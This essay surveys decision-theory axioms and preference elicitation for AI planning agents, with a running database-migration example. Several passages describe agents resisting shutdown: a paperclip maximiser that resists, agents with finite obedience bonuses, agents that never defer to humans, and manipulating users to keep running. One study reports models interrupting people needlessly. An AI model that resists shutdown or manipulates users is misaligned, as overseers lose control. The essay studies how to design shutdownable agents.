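The usual defence of Savage's first axiom is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers server B to server A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay €1 for each swap to a server it prefers. If it starts with A, then after three swaps it has A again and is €3 poorer. Someone could repeat this until the agent had no money left.

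Incomplete preferences allow a milder money pump. The company's managers could not compare exposing customers' addresses to a contractor with closing the shop for a day. Suppose they book the contractor at a €5 discount. They still consider neither option better, so they may swap the booking for a day's closure, and then swap the closure for the contractor at full price. They end up with the same contractor for €5 more. The managers didn't prefer either swap to keeping what they had, so their preferences permitted the loss but didn't require it.

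An agent can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Sami Petersen developed a rule of this kind for incomplete preferences. At the start, the agent rules out every plan that is worse than another available plan, picks one of the rest and follows it. The rule excludes the plan of giving up the discount and then paying full price, because that is worse than keeping the discount.

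Critics of resolute choice argue that it makes an agent's choices depend on the past, or that it requires the agent to act against its own preferences. The second objection is weak in this case, because an agent that refuses to swap the closure for the full-price contractor doesn't prefer the contractor to the closure. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, responds to the first objection by arguing that designers need to know only whether they can train agents to keep to a plan, even if some philosophers would call such agents irrational.

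Another objection to Petersen's rule is that an agent that has settled on a plan behaves as if its preferences were complete. If it chose the closure, it now acts like an agent that prefers the closure. The reply is that the same agent might choose the contractor if it faced the same options afresh, whereas an agent that strictly preferred the closure would not. This reply addresses what the agent prefers, but an owner who worries about what the agent will do after it has picked a plan needs a further guarantee.

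Some economists define preference as choice, which makes completeness trivially true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, and many of them think rationality doesn't require a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps in a person's preferences could be filled without violating the other axioms.

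#### Forced choices

A forced choice between incomparable options can look like a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person with two utility functions who, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies between occasions.

Suppose the managers score the closure 1 for privacy and 0 for sales, and the contractor 0 for privacy and 1 for sales. They choose the closure whenever their weight on privacy exceeds one half. If this weight is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1, they choose the closure about 69% of the time. An observer who assumes a single utility function will conclude that the managers prefer the closure and wrongly choose the contractor the other 31% of the time, even though they never choose an option that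 is worse on both scores.

The premises of Bayesian decision theory can affect whether an AI agent defers to people. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the agent either acts on its own proposal or lets a person accept or reject it. If the agent is certain of the person's utility function and expects the person to make occasional mistakes, letting the person decide can only lower expected utility, so the agent never defers. An agent that is uncertain about the utility function may still defer to someone who seems to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to answer that two options are incomparable.

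#### Agents with deliberate gaps

Thornley wants to build gaps into an agent's preferences so that it doesn't resist being switched off. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible course of the agent's whole existence, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Between trajectories of different lengths, the agent would choose at random, and improving either one would not change this. Designers could train such an agent by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Thornley and his co-authors have tried this with some success on simple agents.

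The argument also requires that the agent not pay to shift probability between options when it has no preference among them. Thornley expects a competent agent to meet this condition, just as people with no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel would not bribe the seller to make one flavour more likely. The agent then won't pay to change how long it is likely to run.

His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely:

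| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it.

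This argument avoids the flaw in the similar argument for the direct move, which was €20 cheaper whether or not the data survived. That argument failed because the company prefers keeping its data to losing them, and a backup makes keeping them more likely. Thornley's agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, so it gains nothing from making the long one more likely.

The agent would not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because each option leaves some chance of every length. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives a length zero probability, since it could not revise that belief later. The guarantee holds only if resisting leaves the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. If the agent loses nothing by resisting, the argument doesn't rule it out. The same neutrality means that the agent won't give up anything to prevent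 an accident that would merely switch it off.

### Independence

Savage's sure-thing principle and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom tell an agent to ignore whatever two options have in common. The hardest case for both is the pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one version, a draw from 100 tickets determines the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
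|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because they would rather have $2,400 for certain than risk getting nothing. They also prefer L₃ to L₄, since they will probably get nothing in either case and may as well try for the larger prize. But the two pairs differ only in the last column, where the options within each pair pay the same amount.

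No utility function fits both preferences. The first requires

0.34 · u(2,400) > 0.01 · u(0) + 0.33 · u(2,500),

and the second requires the opposite inequality. Unlike ordinary risk aversion, this pattern therefore doesn't come from the shape of the utility curve.

John Broome replies that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail, a difference the table leaves out. If the modeller lists these as different outcomes, the preferences no longer violate independence. But a similar redescription can remove the violation from any set of preferences, including the cycle that allowed the money pump. The axiom then excludes nothing unless there are limits on which differences between outcomes may count.

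Lara Buchak instead changes the rule for combining utilities and probabilities. In her theory, the agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. With r(p) = p, this is expected utility. A cautious agent gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. If every dollar counts the same and r(p) = p^1.2, the four lotteries come out as follows:

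- L₁: 0.99^1.2 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.2 × 100 ≈ 2,398
- L₂: 2,400
- L₃: 0.33^1.2 × 2,500 ≈ 661
- L₄: 0.34^1.2 × 2,400 ≈ 658

The agent prefers L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄, as many people do, and its outcomes need no redescription.

The main drawback of giving up independence arises in sequential choices. In the inspection example, an agent that minimizes CVaR abandons its planned direct move once the server has failed. Judged from before the inspection, this switch makes the agent €4.80 worse off, so an agent that foresees it would pay up to €4.80 to fix its choice before learning the result. An agent that maximizes expected utility would never pay to avoid free information in this way.

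Defenders of theories without independence have two main replies. Some again recommend resolute choice, but here it does require the agent to act against its preference at the time. Buchak accepts that an agent may pay to avoid evidence, and distinguishes what is rational for achieving one's ends from what is rational for forming beliefs. A company may find it simpler to ask whether it wants an agent that sometimes pays to avoid evidence. If it doesn't, it has a practical reason to keep independence, even if its managers share Allais's preferences.

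### Precise probabilities

Savage's agent has an exact degree of belief about every event. Daniel Ellsberg's example from 1961 suggests that people treat known and unknown chances differently. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

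The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies the opposite, because both bets in the second pair win on yellow, so yellow doesn't affect the comparison. No probabilities fit both choices. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the bets in the second pair are those in the first with the same prize for yellow added to each.

Defenders of precise probabilities can call this a mistake, like the inconsistent answers to the two descriptions of the disease programmes. Others hold that the evidence sometimes doesn't support an exact figure. The company may have no records of hidden dependencies and be willing to say only that the chance is between 5% and 25%. The average cost is then between €18 and €50 for the direct move and between €30.40 and €32 for the backup plan.

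The agent now needs a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities, and the rules disagree:

- The philosopher Isaac Levi allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the set. Both plans pass, so the choice stays open.
- The maxmin rule, which robust planners use, goes by the least favourable probability. It picks the backup plan, at €32 instead of €50.
- A third rule takes a weighted average of the least and most favourable results. It picks the backup plan if the least favourable result has a weight above about 41%.
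- Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin first drop the probabilities in which the agent has too little confidence and then apply maxmin. If the agent drops everything above 12%, the direct move wins.

Each of the last three rules gives an answer by adding something to the agent's beliefs and utilities, such as pessimism, a weight or a confidence threshold. The company has to choose this addition too, and may find it no easier to justify than a single probability. Agents that use sets of probabilities may also pay to avoid free evidence.

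Benavoli and colleagues argue that critics often confuse how an AI system learns with what it learns. A system can use precise Bayesian updating to learn that a person has imprecise beliefs or incomplete preferences. This answers the complaint that Bayesian learning requires a system to treat people's beliefs as exact. But when the company has no records, the distinction doesn't help it choose a probability for a hidden dependency.

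Even a set of probabilities covers only states that someone has thought of. Suppose the agent assigns 10% to a hidden dependency and 90% to no hidden dependency, then discovers that the old server's disk may be failing. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that such a discovery should leave the ratio between the old probabilities unchanged. If a failing disk gets 5%, the others become 9.5% and 85.5%. Some philosophers have criticized this rule. One reason to doubt it is that the discovery may itself be evidence. If nobody had checked the disk, the company's records may be poor, which would make a hidden dependency more likely.

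### Utilities that depend on the state

Savage's third and fourth axioms separate beliefs from tastes. They require a given outcome to be equally desirable in every state of the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone buying drinks for the weekend likes lemonade better in hot weather than in cold, so the outcome "I drink lemonade" violates the requirement.

Without it, choices don't determine probabilities. In the database example, losses occur only if there is a hidden dependency. Let q be its probability and L the cost of a loss in that state. The backup plan is cheaper when

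0.19 · q · L > 20, or q · L > €105.

A company that backs up its database may believe that q is 10% and L is €1,600, or that q is 20% and L is €800. You can't tell which from its choice, because the choice depends only on the product of q and L. More generally, multiplying the probability of a state by some factor and dividing the utilities in that state by the same factor leaves every expected utility unchanged. (If the probabilities no longer add up to 1, dividing them all by their sum corrects this without changing the ranking of the options.) A side bet on a hidden dependency would reveal q only if the prize is worth the same to the company with and without a dependency.

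The distinction matters as soon as the agent learns something. Before a scan, both versions of the company expect to lose €32 from a direct move's risk to the data. If the scan raises a flag, the first version puts the probability of a dependency at 50% and expects to lose €160, while the second puts it at 69% and expects to lose about €111. Someone who knows only how the company chooses before the scan can't tell how much a flag should change its expected loss.

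Savage's solution is to describe outcomes fully, for example as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But his theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every act, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states. These include an act that assigns "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which the weather is cold. The more precisely the modeller describes the outcomes, the more impossible acts the agent has to rank.

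Benavoli and colleagues drop the requirement and let the AI system learn the value of whole acts, without splitting it into beliefs and tastes. This fits more kinds of preference, but the system may copy a person's false beliefs together with their values. If the managers skip backups because they wrongly think hidden dependencies never occur, an agent that has learned only how they rank acts has no separate belief to correct.

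### Continuity and lexical priority

Savage's sixth axiom is a continuity condition. It implies that even the risk of a disaster doesn't change which of two acts an agent prefers if its probability is small enough. For example, many people who deny that they would risk their lives for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident.

The example shows that people accept such risks, but it doesn't help them decide which to accept. Suppose a direct move could also expose data, costing the company €20 million, and a backup would prevent this. Even ignoring the other losses, the company should skip the €20 backup only if the chance of exposure is below one in a million. At one in 100,000, the average cost of exposure is €200, far more than anything else in the example. The company probably can't measure the difference between these two probabilities,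 but the decision depends on it. Some risk assessments therefore use upper bounds on harm instead of estimates.

Another response is to reject continuity and give the avoidance of disaster lexical priority. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches defend this as a formal version of the precautionary principle, on which decision-makers should err on the side of caution when a catastrophe is possible. Orri Stefánsson objects that such a priority is too sensitive to trivial differences when harm comes in degrees. A health agency with these preferences would spend any amount to prevent one more very minor case of the harm.

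Benavoli and colleagues accept a version of this difficulty. An AI system that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider an instruction to shut down a better candidate for absolute priority, because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

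The argument for lexical priority starts with an ordinary bonus for obeying. Suppose each task the agent completes is worth €50 and obeying a shutdown instruction is worth €100. The agent obeys if resisting would let it complete only one more task, but resists if it could complete three more, because €150 exceeds the bonus. A larger finite bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it, and an infinite bonus makes all ways of obeying equally good. If obeying has lexical priority, no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction, and the agent can still use the value of tasks to choose between equally obedient options.

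This works well when the agent knows whether an action obeys the instruction. But if there is a small chance that it misses a shutdown signal, the agent would put any increase in the probability of obeying, however small, ahead of all its work. It might spend all its time checking for signals.

Thornley's proposal deals with the same problem by giving up completeness instead of continuity. His agent does not have to value obedience, but his guarantee fails when the agent can resist shutdown without sacrificing anything. An agent that gives obedience lexical priority obeys no matter what it must sacrifice, provided that designers can make it care about the instruction in the right way. Thornley doubts that they can do this reliably, partly because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complex human preferences. For example, it is acceptable for an agent to keep a user happy so that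 they leave it running, but not to manipulate them for the same purpose. Benavoli and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to build such priorities into a real system.

### Plans of different scope

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still compare the wrong things. The philosopher John Pollock argued in 2006 that a planner cannot choose between plans simply by comparing their expected values, because plans differ in scope and interact with plans the agent has already adopted.

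Suppose moving the database is worth €100 to the company. The direct move then has an expected value of 100 − 26 = €74, and the backup plan has an expected value of €69.20. A third plan makes a backup, moves the database and also archives old invoices, which costs €5 and is worth €15. Its expected value is €79.20, which is higher than the direct move's only because of the archiving. The backup still costs more than it saves, and the agent could add the archiving to the direct move for a total of €84.

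Pollock considered it impossible in practice to solve this by comparing only plans that cover everything the agent will do, because nobody can search through complete plans for a whole working life. He proposed that an agent keep a master plan and judge each new plan by how much it improves the master plan. In the example, the direct move adds €74, archiving adds €10, and replacing the direct move with the backup plan takes away €4.80. The agent can find a good master plan through such changes, but it can't be sure of finding the best one.

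In an MDP, every policy covers the same states and the same period, so their values are comparable. Pollock's objection then applies to whoever sets the limits of the model. If the model ends when the database reaches the new server, it leaves out the invoices and anything a backup might be useful for next month. A fair comparison therefore requires the same limits for both plans, wide enough to include the effects on the agent's other work.

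### Preferences as a standard

The participants in these disputes all assume that the agent should serve somebody's preferences, and disagree only about what form those preferences have. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question this assumption. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean when they call something fair, kind or private, and that a single utility function hides conflicts between values that have no common measure. They would judge an AI system by standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on.

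On this view, a database agent should protect customers' addresses because that is part of the job, as it would be for a human administrator. Exposing them would still be wrong if the managers came to prefer a cheaper move. A defender of preference models could include the customers' preferences too, or give privacy lexical priority. Either change might produce the right choice, but someone first has to decide that customers count or that privacy comes first, and the managers' preferences don't settle that. Benavoli and colleagues mention the criticism and keep the assumption that the agent should maximize human preferences, without fully endorsing it.

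## Learning a person's preferences

A planner gets its preference model from people, who can answer questions, choose between finished plans, write instructions in plain language or let the agent infer their preferences from their past behaviour. Each of these sources gives the planner incomplete information, some of which may be wrong.

### Bayesian elicitation

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by asking. A Bayesian program treats the person's utility function as one more unknown and repeats four steps:

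1. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each utility function the person might have. These functions usually share a form such as u(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x), where the features f₁ to fₙ measure things like cost or speed and only the weights w₁ to wₙ are unknown.
2. It assumes a model of noisy answers. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the person chooses X over Y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(X) − u(Y))/T)). The choice is close to random when the options are about equally good and almost certain when one is much better. A higher T means noisier answers.
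3. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every utility function by the chance that a person with that function would have given this answer, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. It estimates how useful the answer to each possible question would be, and asks the best one if that is worth the interruption.

Suppose the agent doesn't know how much losing the data would cost the owner. It gives €800 a probability of 70% and €3,000 a probability of 30%.

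| | Loss costs €800 (70%) | Loss costs €3,000 (30%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct move | €26 | €70 | €39.20 |
| Backup first | €30.80 | €33 | €31.46 |
| Best plan once the agent knows | €26 | €33 | €28.10 |

If the agent doesn't ask the owner, it should make a backup, at an average cost of €31.46. If it knew the owner's answer, the average cost would be €28.10. The answer is therefore worth €3.36, and the agent should not ask if interrupting the owner would cost more than that. This is the value of information again, but here the unknown is the owner's preferences instead of a fact about the server.

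At the earlier price of €5 per question, the agent should not ask. Different probabilities would not change this, because the answer is worth at most €4.25. It is worth that much when €3,000 has a probability of about 11.5%, which makes the two plans tie. But the agent can reuse what it learns about the owner. If the company plans ten such moves, one answer is worth €33.60.

A noisy answer is less informative. The table compares two questions under the Bradley–Terry model with T = €10. The last column shows how much each answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the loss, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

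| Question | "Yes" if a loss costs €800 | "Yes" if it costs €3,000 | Value for this choice | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want a backup before this move? | 38% | 98% | €1.81 | 0.27 bits |
| Would you pay €38 to remove a 2% risk of losing the data? | 10% | 90% | €1.92 | 0.46 bits |

The question about €38 provides 70% more information than the other question but is worth only 6% more. Most of the extra information comes from making a "yes" more conclusive, but the agent makes a backup after a "yes" to either question. Many elicitation systems choose questions by expected information because that doesn't require estimating how bad each mistake would be, so they may ask questions whose answers make little difference to the decision.

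### Minimax regret

An agent with no basis for the 70% and 30% can use minimax regret, which needs only the set of utility functions the owner might have. A plan's regret is how much worse it is than the best plan for the owner's true utility function. The agent chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret across that set.

The direct move has no regret if a loss costs €800, but €37 of regret if it costs €3,000. The backup plan has €4.80 of regret in the first case and none in the second. The agent therefore makes a backup. It would do the same if the owner had said only that a loss would cost between €800 and €3,000, because each plan's regret is largest at one end of the range.

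A Bayesian agent would switch to the direct move if the probability of €3,000 fell below 11.5%. An agent using minimax regret would choose the backup as long as €3,000 is possible at all. It would also pay up to €4.80 for a reliable answer, so it would ask a question that costs €4, while the Bayesian agent would not.

In the simplest version, each answer rules out every utility function that contradicts it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, warn that a biased answer can cause such methods to exclude the person's true preferences. Suppose an owner who would lose €3,000 mistakenly turns down the backup. Only €800 remains in the set, so the agent calculates a regret of zero for the direct move, although the true regret is €37. A Bayesian agent would also choose the direct move after that answer, but it would still assign €3,000 a probability of about 1.6%, which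 later answers could raise.

### Systems that choose their own questions

Choosing the best single question each time can be short-sighted, because a question that reveals little on its own may show which question to ask next. Wang and colleagues therefore plan ahead by treating the interview as a Markov decision process, in which the state is the set of answers so far and the reward is the reduction in uncertainty. There are too many possible interviews to examine, so they use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of questions and answers and concentrates on the most promising ones.

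Each simulated answer requires a new update, which has no exact formula. Wang and colleagues approximate the result with a simpler distribution, which takes less than a second. On real and artificial datasets, their method reduced uncertainty more than the simpler rules they compared it with. But the number of questions is fixed in advance, so the method doesn't determine when another question is no longer worth the person's time.

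*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian et al., 2026) combines Bayesian elicitation with a language model that phrases the questions. The system keeps 200 weighted guesses about the user's preferences and measures uncertainty by how much the resulting rankings of the options differ. It can ask the user to compare two options, compare two criteria or confirm a rule, and can also learn from free text. It first looks for the criteria that matter to the user and then asks about their weights. The prior comes from a survey of investors, from which a program extracts rules such as "owners of cryptocurrency tend to tolerate more risk". A developer can read each rule as an English sentence and edit or reject it.

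Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five types of simulated investor, with 50 runs for each. The task was to recommend one of 75 portfolios. The table shows how far the recommendations fell short of the best portfolio, measured by the investor's own utility. OPEN and PEBOL are earlier Bayesian systems.

| System | Average regret after one question |
|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.278 |
| GUIDE with pairwise comparisons only | 0.279 |
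| GUIDE without the search for criteria | above 0.44 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 |
| OPEN | 0.678 |

After five questions, GUIDE's regret was 0.038, more than 90% below that of either earlier system. Tiwari and colleagues credit this good start to both the survey data and the search for criteria. The data alone were not enough, since a version with the survey data but without the search did not start as well. For two of the five investors, GUIDE's regret reached an early low, but its recommendations became less reliable with more questions, and the version with only pairwise comparisons finished with lower regret.

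The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL favours GUIDE in two ways. GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The simulated investors also had linear utility functions, the form GUIDE assumes. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

Language models can also learn to do the updating themselves. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights over five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user weighs these features the same way in every round.

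One copy of the model Gemma 2 learned from the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, and another learned from the users' true choices. The first copy agreed with the program in 84% of cases and the second in 69%, while the original model did little better than chance. A likely reason is that the program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, depend only on the evidence, while a user's true choice may be impossible to predict from a few rounds. The comparison also favors the first copy because it measures agreement with the program that copy learned from, rather than correct predictions of the user's choice.

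Tsvilodub and colleagues partly recovered the model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. Inserting the first model's beliefs into the second improved the second model's recommendations, but they were still worse than the first model's, so the two models also differ in how they use beliefs. Imitation has a drawback for a planner because the model outputs a recommendation, while calculating the value of asking a question requires the probabilities behind that recommendation.

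*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask questions without an explicit utility function. The method removes details one at a time from a complete description of someone's taste in films, starting with the most specific. The model learns to ask the question that would recover each missing detail, so it asks about genres before directors. This works for preferences that are hard to express in numbers, but the agent can't use it to calculate that an answer is worth €3.36.

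### When the agent can act without asking

A missing preference need not prevent the agent from acting. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule for this:

- If some action is acceptable under every preference or objective the person might have, take it.
- If each possibility has an acceptable action but no action suits them all, ask the question that decides between them.
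- If no action meets the requirements, propose the cheapest permitted change to them.

If the owner estimates the loss at between €2,000 and €50,000, the backup is the best plan across that range and the agent can go ahead. If the loss could be either €800 or €3,000, no plan is best in both cases, so under the rule the agent should ask. The rule doesn't account for the cost of asking or the size of the possible mistake, so here the agent would spend €5 on a question to avoid a mistake that would cost at most €4.80.

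Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. The tasks came in pairs that looked alike, but only one task in each pair required a question or a change to the requirements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 occurred on tasks that required neither a question nor a change, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

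These models therefore seem more likely to interrupt people needlessly than to guess when they should ask. But the result depends partly on the prompt. In a separate set of pairs, Astra's score rose from 76.7% to 98.3% when the prompt specified exactly what an answer had to contain. In the main test, Astra recognized all 720 tasks with impossible requirements, but none of its answers passed the full check, because they left out a field the prompt had not clearly asked for.

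### Offering several plans

A planner can offer a few different plans and let the person choose, instead of asking about weights. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) develops methods for selecting which plans to show.

If the planner knows nothing about the person's preferences, it looks for plans that differ as much as possible. One measure of the distance between plans p and q is the share of their actions that they do not have in common:

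δ(p, q) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|,

where A(p) is the set of actions in p. The direct move and the backup plan share one of two actions, so their distance is 1/2. The distance between the direct move and the plan that also archives the copy is 2/3, so a planner that may show only two of these plans would show that pair. Nguyen and colleagues assume that plans with different actions are less likely to be equally good for the user. This can fail, since two plans may use different commands to the same effect.

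In tests, finding plans one at a time, each sufficiently different from the earlier ones, solved more problems than finding the whole set at once. But a poor first plan can make it impossible to find the remaining ones.

Often the planner knows which features matter but not how much. Suppose the user wants to minimize

V = w · time + (1 − w) · cost,

where w is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues judge a set of plans by the average value of V if the user always picks the best plan in the set for their own w. They give an example with seven plans:

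| Plan | Time | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | best if w is above 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | undominated, but never best |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | best if w is between 0.67 and 0.77 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | worse than plan 3 on both |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | undominated, but never best |
| 6 | 11 | 14 | worse than plan 5 on both |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | best if w is below 0.67 |

If every w is equally likely, offering plans 1, 3 and 7 gives an average of 7.32. Offering only plans 1 and 7 gives 7.36, so leaving out plan 3 makes little difference and gives the user less to read. Offering only plan 7 gives 8.5.

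However, if the planner treats every w as equally likely, its results depend on the units. If it converts the times from hours to minutes, plan 1 becomes the best choice for about 95% of the possible weights. The planner therefore needs some idea of how much an hour is worth to the user, even if it never asks for an exact figure.

### From plain language to a planning language

People usually tell an agent what they want in ordinary sentences. A language model can translate these into PDDL, which a planner can use to search for a plan. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* tested the translation step on 90 goals written by employees of a planning company. Half of the goals were impossible to express with the available facts and objects, and the right response was to say so. Six models from 2025 were correct in 92% to 96% of cases.

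Only one answer contained invalid syntax. Each model also produced two to four goals where it should have reported that no goal could express the request. The planner cannot detect these errors. For example, the company might ask the agent to move the database without inconveniencing customers. If the planning model has no facts about customers, the language model might translate only the instruction to move the database. The planner would then find a valid plan, and nothing would show that the condition about customers was missing. These errors were more common with early versions of the prompt, and adding examples of goals that PDDL cannot express reduced them.

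Constraints are harder to translate than goals. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added a one-sentence constraint, such as "if you move the red block, you must move the yellow block immediately after", to standard planning problems. This often halved the share of correct plans, whether the language model wrote the plan itself or translated the problem for a planner. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did about 30% worse.

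PDDL3 has special syntax for constraints, but models did worse with it than with ordinary PDDL. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more syntax errors, probably because the models' training data contained less PDDL3. When models could revise their code up to three times using error messages, most of the remaining errors were in code that ran but left out the constraint or misstated it.

Suppose the company wants a copy of the database before the move, but the model translates this as "a copy exists at some point". Moving the database first and copying it afterwards satisfies this translation and costs the same €30. If the planner happens to make the copy first, the plan is correct and the error stays hidden until a later task.

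Huang and colleagues checked 20 samples for plans that were correct despite wrong code and found none. They call the rate negligible, but finding none in 20 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. A person can catch some of these errors by reading a plain-language version of the code, as GUIDE's developers do with its rules. Neither study asked models to translate how much a preference matters, so the company would still have to supply the €25 figure for a second copy.

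### Whose attitude to risk

An agent can also learn how cautious its user is, but it may not always be right to copy that attitude. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report from the research organization Rethink Priorities, distinguish proxy agents, which represent their users, from off-the-shelf tools, which people use to get a result. They take three possible positions from the philosopher Johanna Thoma:

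- Deferential: the agent should adopt the user's attitude to risk.
- Required: the agent should have one particular attitude, whatever the user's is.
- Permissive: the agent may have any reasonable attitude, including one that its developers choose.

The choice depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If the client's caution is only a strategy for getting money, the gamble did not harm them. If the client also cares about not taking such risks, the gamble was bad for them even though it succeeded. The first view fits the required and permissive positions better, and the second supports deference.

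Clatterbuck and colleagues find deference most plausible for agents that represent someone, such as an assistant that writes emails in the user's name. They think the case for deference is less clear for tools. A self-driving car shouldn't copy a reckless driver, and a doctor doesn't have to order every test an anxious patient wants. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that an agent should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable when it acts for several people or doesn't know the user's attitude.

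An agent that defers to a person also has to know which of the person's attitudes to follow. A manager who dreads data loss might want a backup before every move. Over a thousand moves, backing up first costs €4,800 more on average than moving directly, and the same manager may be just as cautious about the annual budget.

Economists often measure risk attitudes with a list of ten choices that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. In each choice, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person picks A in the first four choices and then switches to B. In Holt and Laury's experiments, between 56% and 81% of participants switched later, which indicates risk aversion.

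Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that hypothetical choices between lotteries are a good basis for training an agent. They judge actual behaviour to be more valid and people's descriptions of their general attitude to risk to be more reliable, so they lean towards imitating behaviour or letting users describe their attitude in words. But records of behaviour often omit the options a person rejected, people remember unusual events best, and a model may apply a general instruction to be cautious where the user would not.

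The database example shows that caution measured over a few dollars can be a bad guide to larger decisions. Someone who chooses A in the first six rows and then switches to B has a coefficient k between about 0.3 and 0.5 per dollar under exponential utility. That is at least a hundred times the 0.003 per euro used earlier for the company, and well above 0.15, the level beyond which extreme caution makes the agent skip the backup. An agent using this measurement would therefore take the larger risk with the database. It would be safer to ask the owner about a choice of the same size, such as paying €20 to reduce the chance of an €800 loss from 2% to 0.1%.

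## Whether language-model agents follow a utility model

An auditor who wants to predict whether an agent will back up a database can fit a utility function to the agent's past choices. This works only if those choices fit such a function, and a language model's choices may not. Four tests can check this:

- Transitivity: the agent's choices never form a cycle, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.
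- Stability: its choice stays the same if someone rewords the question or swaps the options.
- Expected utility: it ranks lotteries by the average utility of their outcomes.
- Agreement between words and actions: an agent that says it prefers a backup makes one when it does the job.

An agent can pass some tests of a utility model and fail others. For example, if it always answers "back up" in a survey but never makes a backup, its answers are transitive and stable but useless to an auditor.

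### Fitting utilities to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer "A" or "B", a format called forced choice. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

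They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. Suppose a language model picks outcome A (safe data for €10) over B (safe data for €30) in 84% of answers, and B over C (lost data) in 98%. If every variance is ½, A lies 1 above B and B lies 2 above C. The fit then predicts that the model will pick A over C in 99.9% of answers, which the auditor can check.

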